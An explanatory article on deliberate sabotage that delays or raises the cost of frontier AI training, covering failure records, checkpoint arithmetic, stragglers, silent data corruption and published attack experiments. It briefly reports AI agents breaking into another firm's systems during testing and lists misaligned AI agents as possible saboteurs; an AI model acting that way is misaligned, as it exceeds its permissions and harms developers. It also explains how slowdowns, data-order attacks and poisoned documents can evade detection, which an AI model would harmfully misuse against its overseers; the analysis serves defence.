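# Sabotage that delays AI development or raises its cost without changing the model

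## How a frontier model is made, and what counts as raising its cost without changing it

Cost-and-delay sabotage of AI development is deliberate interference that makes an AI model more expensive or delays it without changing the model itself much. The victims are the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and the companies that supply those developers with data, chips and electricity. Security research on these companies has mostly dealt with other dangers, chiefly theft of the model and secret tampering with its behaviour. Few cases of sabotage against schedule and budget are publicly documented, so most claims about it rest on indirect evidence: records of accidental machine failures, laboratory experiments, a handful of incidents and some estimates of delay.

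### The stages of development

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Leading companies publish little about how long each stage takes, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually full timetable for a much smaller system. It accounts for the roughly 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of a model with 32 billion weights.

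Developers first collect text, code and images from the web and elsewhere, then remove duplicates, junk and harmful material. The Olmo team cleaned a pool of about 9 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and drew from it a training mix of about 6 trillion. Raw text is plentiful, but good text and the skilled labour needed to select it are scarcer. Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, can't start until the developer has settled the mix.

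Developers also pay people to create training data by writing example answers, rating the model's attempts and setting problems in specialist subjects. The scarce inputs are qualified people and the firms that recruit them. Only the later stages of training need this data, so if a supplier fails during pre-training, the developer may lose no time.

Pre-training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, and some developers own their chips while others rent them. A hundred thousand chips, at a little over a kilowatt each including cooling and networking, draw more than 100 megawatts, and nobody can get that much power at short notice. Every computing stage depends on this supply of chips and power, as do the small experiments researchers use to design the large run. The 56 days for Olmo 3 don't include those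 experiments. The team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer, then quickly applied it to the large one.

Pre-training is a continuous training run that lasts weeks or months on a cluster, a large number of chips connected by one fast network. All the chips must finish a step before the next begins, so one slow machine, known as a straggler, delays the rest. The developer saves checkpoints, copies of the run's state, so that training can resume after a breakdown. Olmo 3's pre-training took about 47 days, including restarts after crashes, and most of that time was on 1,024 chips. The scarce resource is uninterrupted time on the whole cluster, and all later training cannot begin until pre-training has produced the base model.

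Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems and the training software strengthens whatever led to good answers. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with answers that a program or a person can check. It also needs staff with good judgement, because there is too little theory to predict the best settings. For that reason, the Olmo team ran each stage several times. Its post-training took about nine days. Reinforcement learning took five of those days, and the team lost at least one of them to unstable systems.

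The split of computing between these stages varies. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on another small model, attributes about 235,000 of roughly 250,000 chip-hours to pre-training and about 4,000 to post-training. Post-training probably takes a larger share in frontier models, since the *International AI Safety Report* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when models are used.

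Developers test checkpoints between stages to decide which to carry forward, and test the finished model for dangerous abilities before anyone outside can use it. Evaluators' time and secure places to run the tests are scarce, and the developer doesn't release the model until the results are in. After release, the developer needs chips again to serve customers and earn revenue.

### What the definition covers

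Information security sorts harms by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these categories to AI developers. Confidentiality means keeping weights, training data and proprietary methods secret. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the model, its data or the systems that train it. Availability means that the infrastructure for developing and running AI has minimal downtime.

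Cost-and-delay sabotage attacks the availability of what a developer needs to build models, so it does not include espionage. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. If the charge is true, this was a breach of confidentiality that did not in itself delay training.

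Banerjee and Aarne think market incentives already protect availability well, and they devote their report to integrity. They mention attackers who put bugs or inefficiencies into training infrastructure to slow development. They leave these attacks out of scope but call them "quite plausible", especially in an intense race between the United States and China.

Searching for research on this subject under "availability" can mislead, because machine learning papers very often use "availability attack" to mean an attack on a model's overall accuracy. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses the word this way in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, where "availability poisoning" means corrupting the training data so that the model gets worse on everything and becomes useless. Spam filters were an early target. Researchers fed one junk mail full of words from ordinary letters, and it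 began to flag legitimate mail as spam. Users lost the service because the model had changed, so the attack falls outside the definition. What Banerjee and Aarne call "model sabotage", the deliberate weakening of a model's abilities, falls outside it for the same reason. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms underneath a model to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies, and much of cost-and-delay sabotage belongs there.

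A model's weights start as random numbers, and training usually goes through the data in a random order, so two unsabotaged runs of the same recipe end with different weights and somewhat different test scores. Nobody can therefore show that a released model is identical to the one that would have existed without an attack. The workable standard for "without changing the model" is that any difference stays within the ordinary variation between runs.

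Even that standard is hard to apply, because measuring the variation means training the same model several times. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of a small research model, trained each configuration only once, although a run cost about six dollars. It therefore adds a caveat to the differences it reports between models. A developer whose run costs hundreds of millions is very unlikely to repeat it just to measure the variation. Whether a frontier model is "unchanged" is therefore a judgement, based on smaller models and on whether the test scores were close to what the developer had predicted.

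The boundary also moves with what the victim does next. Suppose a recipe calls for a fixed amount of useful computing C, on N chips, and let e stand for effective training time, the share of elapsed time in which the run makes progress that it keeps. The run then lasts

T = C / (N × e)

where C is in chip-days and T in days. If sabotage pushes e down from 95 to 90 per cent (the numbers are only for illustration), a 47-day run like that of Olmo 3 needs about two and a half days more. A developer who waits gets the same model late. One who must release on the planned day, or whose money runs out then, stops with about 5 per cent less training done and ships a somewhat weaker model. The same attack is cost-and-delay sabotage in the first case and degradation in the second.

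Lost time can lower a model's quality. After the first release of Olmo 3, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and got a better model, Olmo 3.1 Think. If an attacker had used up those three weeks before a fixed deadline, the public would have received the earlier version.

### Four routes to loss

The simplest method is to destroy work that the developer then has to redo. If a training run crashes, the cluster has to recompute everything since the last usable checkpoint. The loss is the time since that checkpoint plus the time to restart, so it depends heavily on how often the developer saves checkpoints and whether they survive. Deleting datasets or spoiling experiments also forces the developer to redo work.

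Sabotage can also slow the work without breaking anything or erasing progress. The loss then grows until somebody notices the slowdown and finds its cause. A run at 90 per cent of its proper speed needs about 11 per cent more time for the same training, which adds ten days to a three-month run.

An attacker who never touches the training run can still withhold or destroy the data, chips, electricity or supplier services it needs. The loss depends on how easily the developer can replace them. A developer with a second supplier or spare stock may lose very little, but losing a large piece of electrical equipment with a long waiting list could cause a delay of many months, regardless of its price.

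The remaining way to cause delay and expense is to make the developer redo work as a precaution. Suppose a company discovers that someone has slipped altered documents into its training data. It must work out which checkpoints were saved after the model had trained on them, and the safe choice is to return to an earlier one. Finding the documents can take a long time. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off, in models of up to 13 billion weights. So few documents are difficult to find among trillions of tokens, and failing to find any proves little. In the company's case, the attacker meant to change the model but failed because the developer caught the attempt before release. The developer still has to pay for the investigation, the halt and the repeated weeks of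 training. This counts as cost-and-delay sabotage because the definition depends on the effect of a deliberate act, not on what the attacker hoped to achieve.

The loss from this route depends on the victim's records and how it responds. A company with good records of the data each checkpoint was trained on can go back a few days. One without them might restart from the beginning, or stop everything while it checks. Precautionary stops, which developers order because they no longer trust their systems or want to check them, give some idea of the scale. OpenAI paused frontier training in September 2026 and restarted on 1 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The pause came after the company's own AI agents broke into another firm's systems during testing. This was not sabotage, but it shows that a leading developer will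 stop its most important work over a loss of confidence, even when its machines are intact.

Extra security checks can also slow everyday work permanently, and they take staff away from other jobs. One person familiar with the matter told The Indian Express that in August an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

### Money and calendar time

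Developers usually calculate the cost of a model by multiplying chip-hours by a market price. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to report a cost of $5.576 million for its V3 model. The Olmo team preferred to report elapsed days because it considered them more representative of what training takes. At the team's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 56 days on 1,024 chips cost $2.75 million, or about $49,000 a day. The extra 21 days of training for Olmo 3.1 used only 224 chips and would have cost roughly $226,000 at the same price, compared with over $1 million on the full cluster.

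So an attacker can cost a developer money without delaying its model. Suppose someone ruins a side experiment that had run for 36 hours on 256 chips, the size of one of the Olmo team's fine-tuning trials. Repeating it costs about $18,000, but the release date stays the same if there are spare chips and nothing else is waiting for the result.

A delay can also take up time without wasting much computing, most easily when a training run has not yet begun, because the developer can use its chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments in the meantime. Anthropic delayed pre-training of a new base model to strengthen its safeguards against theft, and paused training of its next flagship for more than a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026)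 reports a delay of at least six weeks, possibly the same one. These were also precautionary stops.

Delay still has a cost. NDTV reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock-market listing, warned that pauses in training could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. A count of chip-hours leaves out such losses, and their size depends on what rivals do in the meantime. For a company in a close race, the lost weeks may well matter more than the computing bill.

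### Who might do it, and what falls outside

Insiders already have legitimate access to a developer's or supplier's systems and may act on a grievance. In 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, blamed an intern for interfering with model training. Criminals want money, and although Banerjee and Aarne see little profit for them in altering a model, the owner of a halted cluster might well pay to get it running again. Activists who think AI is dangerous, or who resent a nearby data centre, could move from protest to damage. A rival company would benefit from delaying a competitor's model but would risk prosecution. States have the most resources, and in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect them to threaten rivals' AI projects with anything from covert degradation of training runs to physical attack.

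Researchers disagree about how soon states would act on this. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the AI powers already face the threat of sabotage from one another. Banerjee and Aarne thought state sabotage of models was unlikely at the level of AI that existed when they wrote, because the United States and China were not in an urgent race and weapons development did not yet depend on AI. But they found it plausible that AI would soon become central to weapons and their development, and they expected states to attempt sabotage if it did. Their reasoning concerns attacks that weaken a model, but it also applies to attacks that delay one, since a state has little reason to risk exposure to delay a rival's product launch. Banerjee and Aarne also list misaligned AI agents, systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, among the possible attackers.

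Some things that slow AI development are not sabotage. Export controls withhold chips by law. Residents who object to a data centre at a planning hearing, or sue to stop it, are using ordinary rights, even if they delay a cluster by years. Accidents are not sabotage either, because nobody intends them. But a chip that burns out stops a run just as a deliberately broken one would, and developers have counted and timed such failures in detail.

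## What records of large training runs show about interruptions and recovery

Large training runs break down several times a day even without sabotage. One broken part can stop the whole cluster, and larger clusters have more parts that can break. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for AI chips, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would probably have its first network link failure within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average. Operators' records of these breakdowns give some idea of how much disruption a run can withstand and how much sabotage could be mistaken for accidental failures.

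### How often runs stop

Meta trained OPT, an early model with 175 billion weights, on 992 chips. The run stopped more than 40 times in two weeks, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024).

Meta later published a much fuller record for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on up to 16,384 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of pre-training. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to settings and data, and the other 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The largest group was faults in the AI chips and their memory. The paper's counts for these add up to 268, or 64 per cent of the 419, although it gives the share as 58.7 per cent. Software bugs caused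 54 stops, and network switches and cables caused 35. The run spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training, so the average loss per stop was less than 17 minutes. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, the system that manages ByteDance's training clusters. It counts incidents in 778,135 jobs of all sizes over three months. About 39,700 were failures with a clear error message, 6,100 were failures without one (mostly jobs that hung), and 9,600 were cases where engineers stopped a job to change its code or data. These totals cover a whole platform, so they don't give a failure rate for one large run. A three-month run on 9,600 chips provides better evidence of that rate. ByteRobust resolved 175 incidents during that run, or about one every 12 hours.

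Wan and colleagues also say the Llama 3 run had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. But that figure is the 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones. Unexpected stops came about every 3.1 hours, and hardware failures about every four hours.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. A recurring job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If each server holds eight chips, as in the Llama 3 cluster, that is one interruption every 2.6 hours. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, so Meta's machines seem to have become more reliable. New hardware can undo such gains. *SIGMA* (2025), a report on training with recently introduced AI chips, describes frequent disruptions that greatly lengthened training.

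Google has published the share of time that its training runs spend productively, but it has said much less about individual failures. *Gemini* (2023) reports a share of 97 per cent for the company's largest job at the time, up from 85 per cent. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a lower share for a later run, which *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) notes was larger and spread over several data centres.

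| Run | Chips | Average time between stops | Effective training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, Meta (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | up to 16,384 | 2.8 hours | over 90% |
| Three-month run, ByteDance (Wan and colleagues) | 9,600 | about 12 hours | up to 97% |
| Recurring job, Meta (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 32,000 | about 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Gemini 2.5, Google (*Gemini 2.5*) | several groups of 8,960 | – | 93.4% |

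The figures in the last column are only roughly comparable, because Google counts the time its chips spend computing while Meta and ByteDance count the time spent on useful training. They also don't reflect slowdowns, so a run that never stopped but trained at half speed would score close to 100 per cent.

### From failure to restart

ByteDance, for example, keeps these losses small by detecting faults quickly. Monitoring programs on each machine check the network, chips and operating system every few seconds. They detect common hardware faults within a minute, and often within ten seconds. Without them, the training software would typically wait about ten minutes for a failed machine to respond before timing out.

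If the alert clearly identifies one machine, the controller stops the run and removes that machine. Otherwise it stops the run and tests the chips, then the connections between them. If the tests find nothing, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the run. If the run fails again, the controller restores the previous version of the code, in case a recent change caused the failure. As a last resort, it divides the machines into groups in two different ways and replays a reduced version of the job on each group. The faulty machine is the one that was in a failing group both times.

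Wan and colleagues report that the simple measures resolved most failures in 19 large runs. Removing a machine straight away resolved 33 per cent, restarting resolved 23 per cent and undoing code changes resolved 9 per cent. Only about 1 per cent needed the replay.

ByteDance would rather remove too many machines than leave thousands idle while engineers look for the exact fault. When a job hangs, the software compares what each machine is doing, finds the ones that differ from the majority and removes the whole group they belong to. This can remove eight machines when only one or two are faulty. Engineers test the removed machines while the run continues.

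Spare machines then replace the ones that failed. ByteDance keeps its spares switched on in a low-power state, with their software loaded and their health checked. It uses past failure rates to calculate how many spares would be enough in 99 per cent of cases, which was four for a run on 1,024 machines. A much smaller project, *LLM360 K2* (2025), kept four spare servers for the 60 it was using.

Finally, the machines reconnect, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since it was saved. Before ByteRobust, this stage often took ByteDance more than ten minutes on 10,000 chips. It takes longer on larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections took 17 seconds on 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds on 98,000. ByteDance saves time by keeping checkpoints in the memory of other machines in the cluster, chosen so that a group of machines and its backups are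 unlikely to be lost together. It can save a checkpoint after every training step and lose less than 1 per cent of its speed, so there is very little work to repeat. According to *Gemini 2.5*, Google avoids most full restarts by continuing with fewer chips while the broken part recovers. Each interruption then delays training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more.

### The arithmetic of checkpoints

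How often should a developer save, when each checkpoint itself takes time? A failure falls, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, as *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) explains, so it destroys half an interval's work. Let d be the time needed to save a checkpoint, M the mean time between failures, R the time needed to restart and τ the interval between checkpoints. The share of time lost is then roughly

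L ≈ d/τ + τ/(2M) + R/M

The first term is time spent saving, the second is repeated work and the third is restarting. Lengthening the interval shrinks the first term and increases the second, and their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at

τ ≈ √(2dM)

This result dates from 1974. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified derivation.

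Suppose a training run needs 60 days of useful work on 16,000 chips, at $2 per chip-hour, or $768,000 a day. Saving its progress takes one minute and restarting takes ten. If something fails every 180 minutes, saving about every 19 minutes wastes the least time. The run then loses 5.3 per cent of its time to saving, 5.3 per cent to repeated work and 5.6 per cent to restarts. These losses total about 16 per cent, so the run takes about 71.5 days.

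If failures come twice as often, every 90 minutes, the best interval falls to about 13 minutes and the loss rises to about 26 per cent. The run then takes about 81 days and costs roughly $7.4 million more.

To do this by causing crashes, an attacker would have to add about eight stops a day for all 81 days, or some 650 stops that each cost the developer about $11,000. The developer would surely notice its failure rate doubling. One extra stop a day would be much harder to spot, since a run that averages eight random failures a day will often have five or eleven. But it would add only about 28 hours and $900,000 over the run. Each stop also triggers a diagnosis, so every one the attacker caused would have to look like an ordinary fault.

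Faster recovery makes crashes even less effective as sabotage. If the developer in this example cut its restart time from ten minutes to one, it would lose about 16 per cent with a failure every 90 minutes, the same as it lost with ten-minute restarts and half as many failures.

*Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) points out that the approximation only works when saving and restarting take little time compared with the gap between failures. It breaks down on the largest clusters. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a 100,000-chip run would fail every 18 minutes and need ten minutes to restart, so restarts alone would take 56 per cent of the time. If each save takes one minute, the approximation gives a total loss of 89 per cent. If failures come every 15 minutes instead, it gives a loss of more than 100 per cent, which is impossible.

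Meta responded by dividing the cluster into replicas, groups of thousands of chips that each hold a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its replica restarts and the others continue. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three, which would raise effective training time from 44 to 80 per cent. The 44 per cent figure may be too low, because it assumes a failure every 18 minutes. At the failure rate Meta recorded on 32,000 chips, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every 50 minutes, and ten-minute restarts would take up a fifth of the time.

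Real runs also depart from the formula in other ways. It assumes a constant failure rate and a constant saving time, and *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) warns that a particular system's failure rate can be hard to estimate. If a cluster keeps computing while it saves, as ByteDance's does, d is almost zero and restarts account for most of the loss.

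The simple formula also assumes that the developer notices a failure at once. If not, the delay adds to the loss, and the latest checkpoint may already contain the error. Theorists disagree about what the interval between checkpoints should be in this case. Saxena and colleagues conclude that when detection is very slow, the interval should be at least as long as the detection delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that the usual interval is still about right.

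### Stragglers

A straggler, or slow machine, is harder to trace than a crash, which usually leaves an error message or a dead machine. The straggler keeps working and slows down the whole cluster, so every machine looks equally likely to be the cause.

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, measured how much time training jobs at ByteDance lost because some machines took longer than others. They took timing records from 3,079 pre-training jobs that ran between January and May 2024 on at least 128 chips each. For each job, they simulated how long it would have taken if every machine had needed the same time for the same kind of work. They checked the simulator by slowing one worker in a small job, and its estimates were within about 5 per cent of the real slowdown.

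Stragglers slowed 42.5 per cent of the jobs by at least 10 per cent and wasted 10.4 per cent of the chip-hours across all the jobs.

Broken machines accounted for most of the slowdown in only 1.7 per cent of the slow jobs. More often, jobs were slow because engineers had divided the model unevenly between the chips, some chips had received longer texts than others, or the software on different machines had paused at different times to clear its memory. But when broken machines were the main cause, the job took about three times as long as it should have, compared with 1.28 times for the average slow job.

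So it is not unusual for a run to take 10 per cent longer than necessary, and an engineer investigating it will probably suspect the design of the job first. This makes a slowdown much easier for a saboteur to hide than a crash. In the Llama 3 run, the midday heat alone changed the speed by 1 to 2 per cent. A lasting slowdown of even 1 per cent would add about 17 hours and $550,000 to the invented run above.

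The ByteDance figures may not apply to a frontier run. Lin and colleagues discarded faulty records and jobs that had restarted more than 15 times, which left 38 per cent of the jobs and 56 per cent of the chip-hours. Their method also could not isolate delays inside the most closely linked groups of chips. They think they may have underestimated the problem. But staff watch the very largest jobs closely, and bigger jobs were not noticeably slower. Detection has also improved since 2024, and ByteDance now runs part of this analysis on live jobs. In its first month, the tool helped find faulty machines in three cases.

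Meta tested its diagnostic tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, all of which made the job hang. The tool identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of them. Salpekar and colleagues also use the tool to look for slow machines, but they give no comparable success rate for that. *MCCL* cites a study in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average.

### Silent data corruption

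A defective chip sometimes returns a wrong answer without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google expected it to affect Gemini's training every week or two, and Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 stops to it. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, by Lei, Zheng and colleagues, reports 18 incidents in 35 million chip-hours at ByteDance. On 16,000 chips, that rate would mean about one incident every five days, which is roughly consistent with the Google and Meta figures.

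Interruptions caused by corrupted numbers are rare compared with crashes but take far longer to resolve. Meta's 32,000-chip job had 37 of them, all from seven servers, and each took between several hours and several days to investigate.

One reason is that the symptoms often appear far from the fault. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) describes a case in which a chip made an error while preparing data and the program crashed a few steps later, at a correct line of code. In such cases, engineers can spend days or weeks looking for a bug before they suspect the hardware. The chips also combine their results at every training step, so one wrong number can spread to every copy of the model.

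Many of these faults are also intermittent. When ByteDance's engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint, the loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, spiked in six of them, though not always at the same step. The other four runs were normal. Standard hardware tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective chips that Zheng and colleagues examined, because many chips failed only on particular calculations with particular data. A year earlier, Wan and colleagues had reported that one widely used test found 70 per cent. Careful testing of new chips doesn't solve the problem either, because only a quarter of the faults appeared before ByteDance put the chips into service, and 40 per cent appeared after about a year.

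Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding a fault that appears only once in a thousand attempts, using the older method of replaying the job, takes as much computing as 29 per cent of a full training run. They give this estimate in arguing for their own method, which runs identical data through two halves of the cluster and looks for the first point where the results differ. The comparison only works if healthy chips produce exactly the same numbers every time, so ByteDance had to remove the small random differences that training software normally allows. Training can now resume within about an hour of isolating the faulty part, and engineers confirm later which chip is defective. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) tried a remedy that needs less computing: repeating the latest training step whenever the numbers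 look suspicious. This worked well, but their largest model had only 1.3 billion weights.

It is often unclear whether a faulty chip has damaged the model. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) finds that the loss can stay much the same while the weights drift away from those that healthy machines would have produced. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, points out that loss curves are a poor guide because they average over millions of operations. A developer who discovers a faulty chip may therefore not know which checkpoints it can trust. On earlier large runs, Google had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupt, though much of the original work may have been fine. A saboteur could create the same doubt on purpose.

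### Selective publication and adaptive attackers

Nearly all of these figures come from Meta, ByteDance and Google. Several of their papers present a system that the company built, which gives it a reason to choose runs in which the system performed well. ByteDance's 97 per cent is the highest level that the run reached, and a company whose run went badly wrong is less likely to write a paper about it. The records also do not separate accidents from deliberate acts. Meta's lists of causes have no entry for sabotage, so an undiscovered case would probably be counted among the software bugs, timeouts or unknown causes.

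Most accidental failures are independent and affect one machine at a time. ByteDance calculates its number of spares on that assumption, and its replay test works best when only one machine is faulty. An attacker might disable many machines at once, or target the checkpoints and spares that make recovery quick, and could change methods when engineers began to detect the attack. An average failure rate is a poor guide to such losses, so experiments with deliberate interference are also needed. Recovery software is built on the assumption that its operators can be trusted, so protecting against an insider who controls it depends on access controls, however quickly the cluster can restart.

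## What controlled experiments show about attacks that lengthen training

Few researchers have tried to make training take longer. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks that make AI models use more time or energy. Of the 25 attacks in its main table, 24 make a finished model run slower or use more electricity, for example by feeding it text that provokes very long answers. Only one increases the time or energy needed for training. Other experiments have interfered with training in ways that damage the model, and they help show how easily a developer could detect interference and what protection costs.

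Some of the 24 take place during training, so they are easy to confuse with cost-and-delay sabotage. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022), the attacker interferes with training so that the finished model uses more energy whenever someone runs it. This raises the developer's bills after release by changing the model, so the attack falls outside the definition. When Brachemi Meftah and colleagues repeated the attack on four combinations of model and data, energy use rose by only 0.6 to 2.4 per cent.

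### Data that is harder to learn

The one attack on training costs comes from *Stealthy Energy Consumption-oriented Attacks on Training Stage in Deep Learning* (Chen and Li, 2023), which considers customers who rent a cloud service to train their models. The attacker can replace some of the customer's training images with altered ones but can't change anything else. Each altered image looks almost the same as the original, and a model can still classify it correctly, but with much less confidence. Chen and Li expected a model to need more passes through the data to learn from such images.

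The experiments tested the attack on small image models, using two sets of tiny pictures. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of things such as trucks, and SVHN has about 73,000 of digits. The attacker altered 2, 10 or 18 per cent of the images. In some tests the attacker knew the design of the victim's model, and in others the attacker worked from a different one.

The paper's headline result is that training took up to 88 per cent more passes through the data. That figure comes from a single test in which the attacker knew the model's design and had altered 18 per cent of the images, and the customer stopped training once the model was 89 per cent accurate. The results for that test are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that training took 16 passes with clean data and 30 with altered data. With the same model and altered images but a target of 87 per cent, training took 6 per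 cent fewer passes than normal. The average increase over the eight accuracy targets tested was about 41 per cent, and no other CIFAR-10 setting had a higher average. The abstract also claims 88 per cent for attackers who don't know the design, but the largest increase for such attackers on CIFAR-10 was 68 per cent.

Customers can also stop training when the model hasn't improved for a certain number of passes. Under that rule, the effect ranged from 13 per cent fewer passes to 50 per cent more.

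Two of the SVHN tests took about ten times as many passes as normal. But in both, the target was 94 per cent accuracy and the model reached 94.36 per cent with clean data, so a tiny loss of accuracy would put the target almost out of reach. A larger model that could reach 95.16 per cent needed between 11 per cent fewer and 19 per cent more passes than normal to hit the same target.

The finished models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Chen and Li give one figure for each setting and don't report the spread between repeated runs, so it is hard to know how much of the slowdown was due to chance. They suggest that a few altered images may sometimes help a model learn, which would explain why some runs got faster. Random variation seems at least as likely to me, given how much the results vary.

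The paper tests no defence, though it notes that other stopping rules might defeat the attack. Limiting the number of training passes would cap the customer's bill but make the model slightly less accurate.

### Changing only the order of the data

In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) changed only the order in which the model received its training examples. Their attacker knows nothing about the model or the data in advance but controls how examples reach the model in batches, the groups it processes at each training step.

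Order matters because each batch changes the weights before the next one arrives. Let g_j be the direction in which batch j would move the starting weights, H_j a measure of how that direction changes as the weights move, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. After one pass through the data, the weights have changed by roughly

Δθ ≈ −η Σ g_j + η² Σ_{k<j} H_j g_k

Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches, so an attacker who chooses the order can use it to hinder learning. This term contains η², so it shrinks quickly as the steps get smaller, and the attacks needed a fairly high learning rate to work.

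The researchers tested for a slowdown by interfering with only the tenth of 100 passes while training a small image model on CIFAR-10. The model lost much of its progress and took a very long time to recover. In one version of the test, its performance was still 3 per cent below normal at the hundredth pass.

Shumailov and colleagues describe this as more than 90 passes of degraded training, but a developer who noticed the drop could lose far fewer. The developer could return to a checkpoint from just before the drop and repeat one pass, and even starting again from scratch would waste only ten. The loss is large only if the developer keeps training in the hope that the model will recover. The test also ended at the hundredth pass, so it doesn't show how many more passes the model would have needed to catch up. A developer who stopped there would finish on time with a worse model, so the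 attack would have degraded the model rather than delayed it.

In other tests, the interference continued until training ended and damaged the model. Moving examples between batches reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91 per cent to 31 per cent or less, and the models reached even those scores during the first pass through the data, before the interference began. Changing only the order of whole batches lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points on CIFAR-10 and by 22 to 24 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more categories. It made almost no difference to a small text model that sorted news articles, although moving examples between batches reduced that model's accuracy by up to 34 points. The researchers also used the order of the data to plant backdoors. These attacks would delay a developer only if it discovered the damage and trained the model again.

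Shumailov and colleagues tested no defence either, but they recommend that developers be able to show the source of the randomness used to select their data. Chen and Li consider the attack impractical because training software normally shuffles the data, but an attacker who controls the order may have taken over the shuffling itself. Developers could record the order in which examples reach the model and compare it with the intended order. This would probably take few resources, but it only helps if the attacker can't alter the record.

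### Sabotage that looks like bad luck

Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, consider an attacker who plants a corrupted add-on in the software that runs the training calculations. One of their attacks disturbs training slightly to try to lower the finished model's score by 1 to 3 percentage points. The victim pays for the whole run and gets a worse model on time, so this is not sabotage that adds delay or cost, but it shows why slight interference is hard to prove. Engineers who see a slightly disappointing score will probably blame their settings or bad luck, and Rahaman and colleagues argue that they could not easily attribute it to an attack without an undisturbed run for comparison.

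By contrast, another attack in the same paper corrupts a few weights in a finished model. It cut one image model's accuracy from 89 per cent to 0.5 per cent, a drop too large to be mistaken for bad luck.

The researchers tested the subtle attack on nine combinations of image model and dataset, running each three times. Whether a loss of 1 to 3 points is within normal variation depends on the model. In a separate experiment, they trained six image models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without this sabotage, again three times each. The standard deviation between runs, a measure of their spread, was 0.1 points for one model but 1.6 points for another.

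Suppose a developer has m undisturbed runs of the same recipe, and their scores have a standard deviation of s. As a rule of thumb, another run is suspiciously bad if it falls below their average by more than

2s × √(1 + 1/m)

With three comparison runs and a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the threshold is about 0.7 points, so the developer would notice even a one-point loss. If the standard deviation is 1.6 points, the threshold rises to 3.7 points and the whole attack could go unnoticed. Three runs are also too few to estimate the standard deviation reliably, so a careful developer would want a larger gap before suspecting sabotage.

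A frontier developer usually can't afford even one comparison run. Returning to a checkpoint and repeating a short stretch of training on other machines is cheaper. ByteDance similarly compares two halves of a cluster, but to find defective chips. If both halves run the same corrupted software, they may agree on the same wrong answer, so one half would need software from a separate source.

Engineers can check training speed more easily than model quality, because they can time a few training steps on machines they trust without waiting for a finished model. But they have to suspect a problem before they'd run this test, and machines that are slow for ordinary reasons can hide a small slowdown caused by sabotage.

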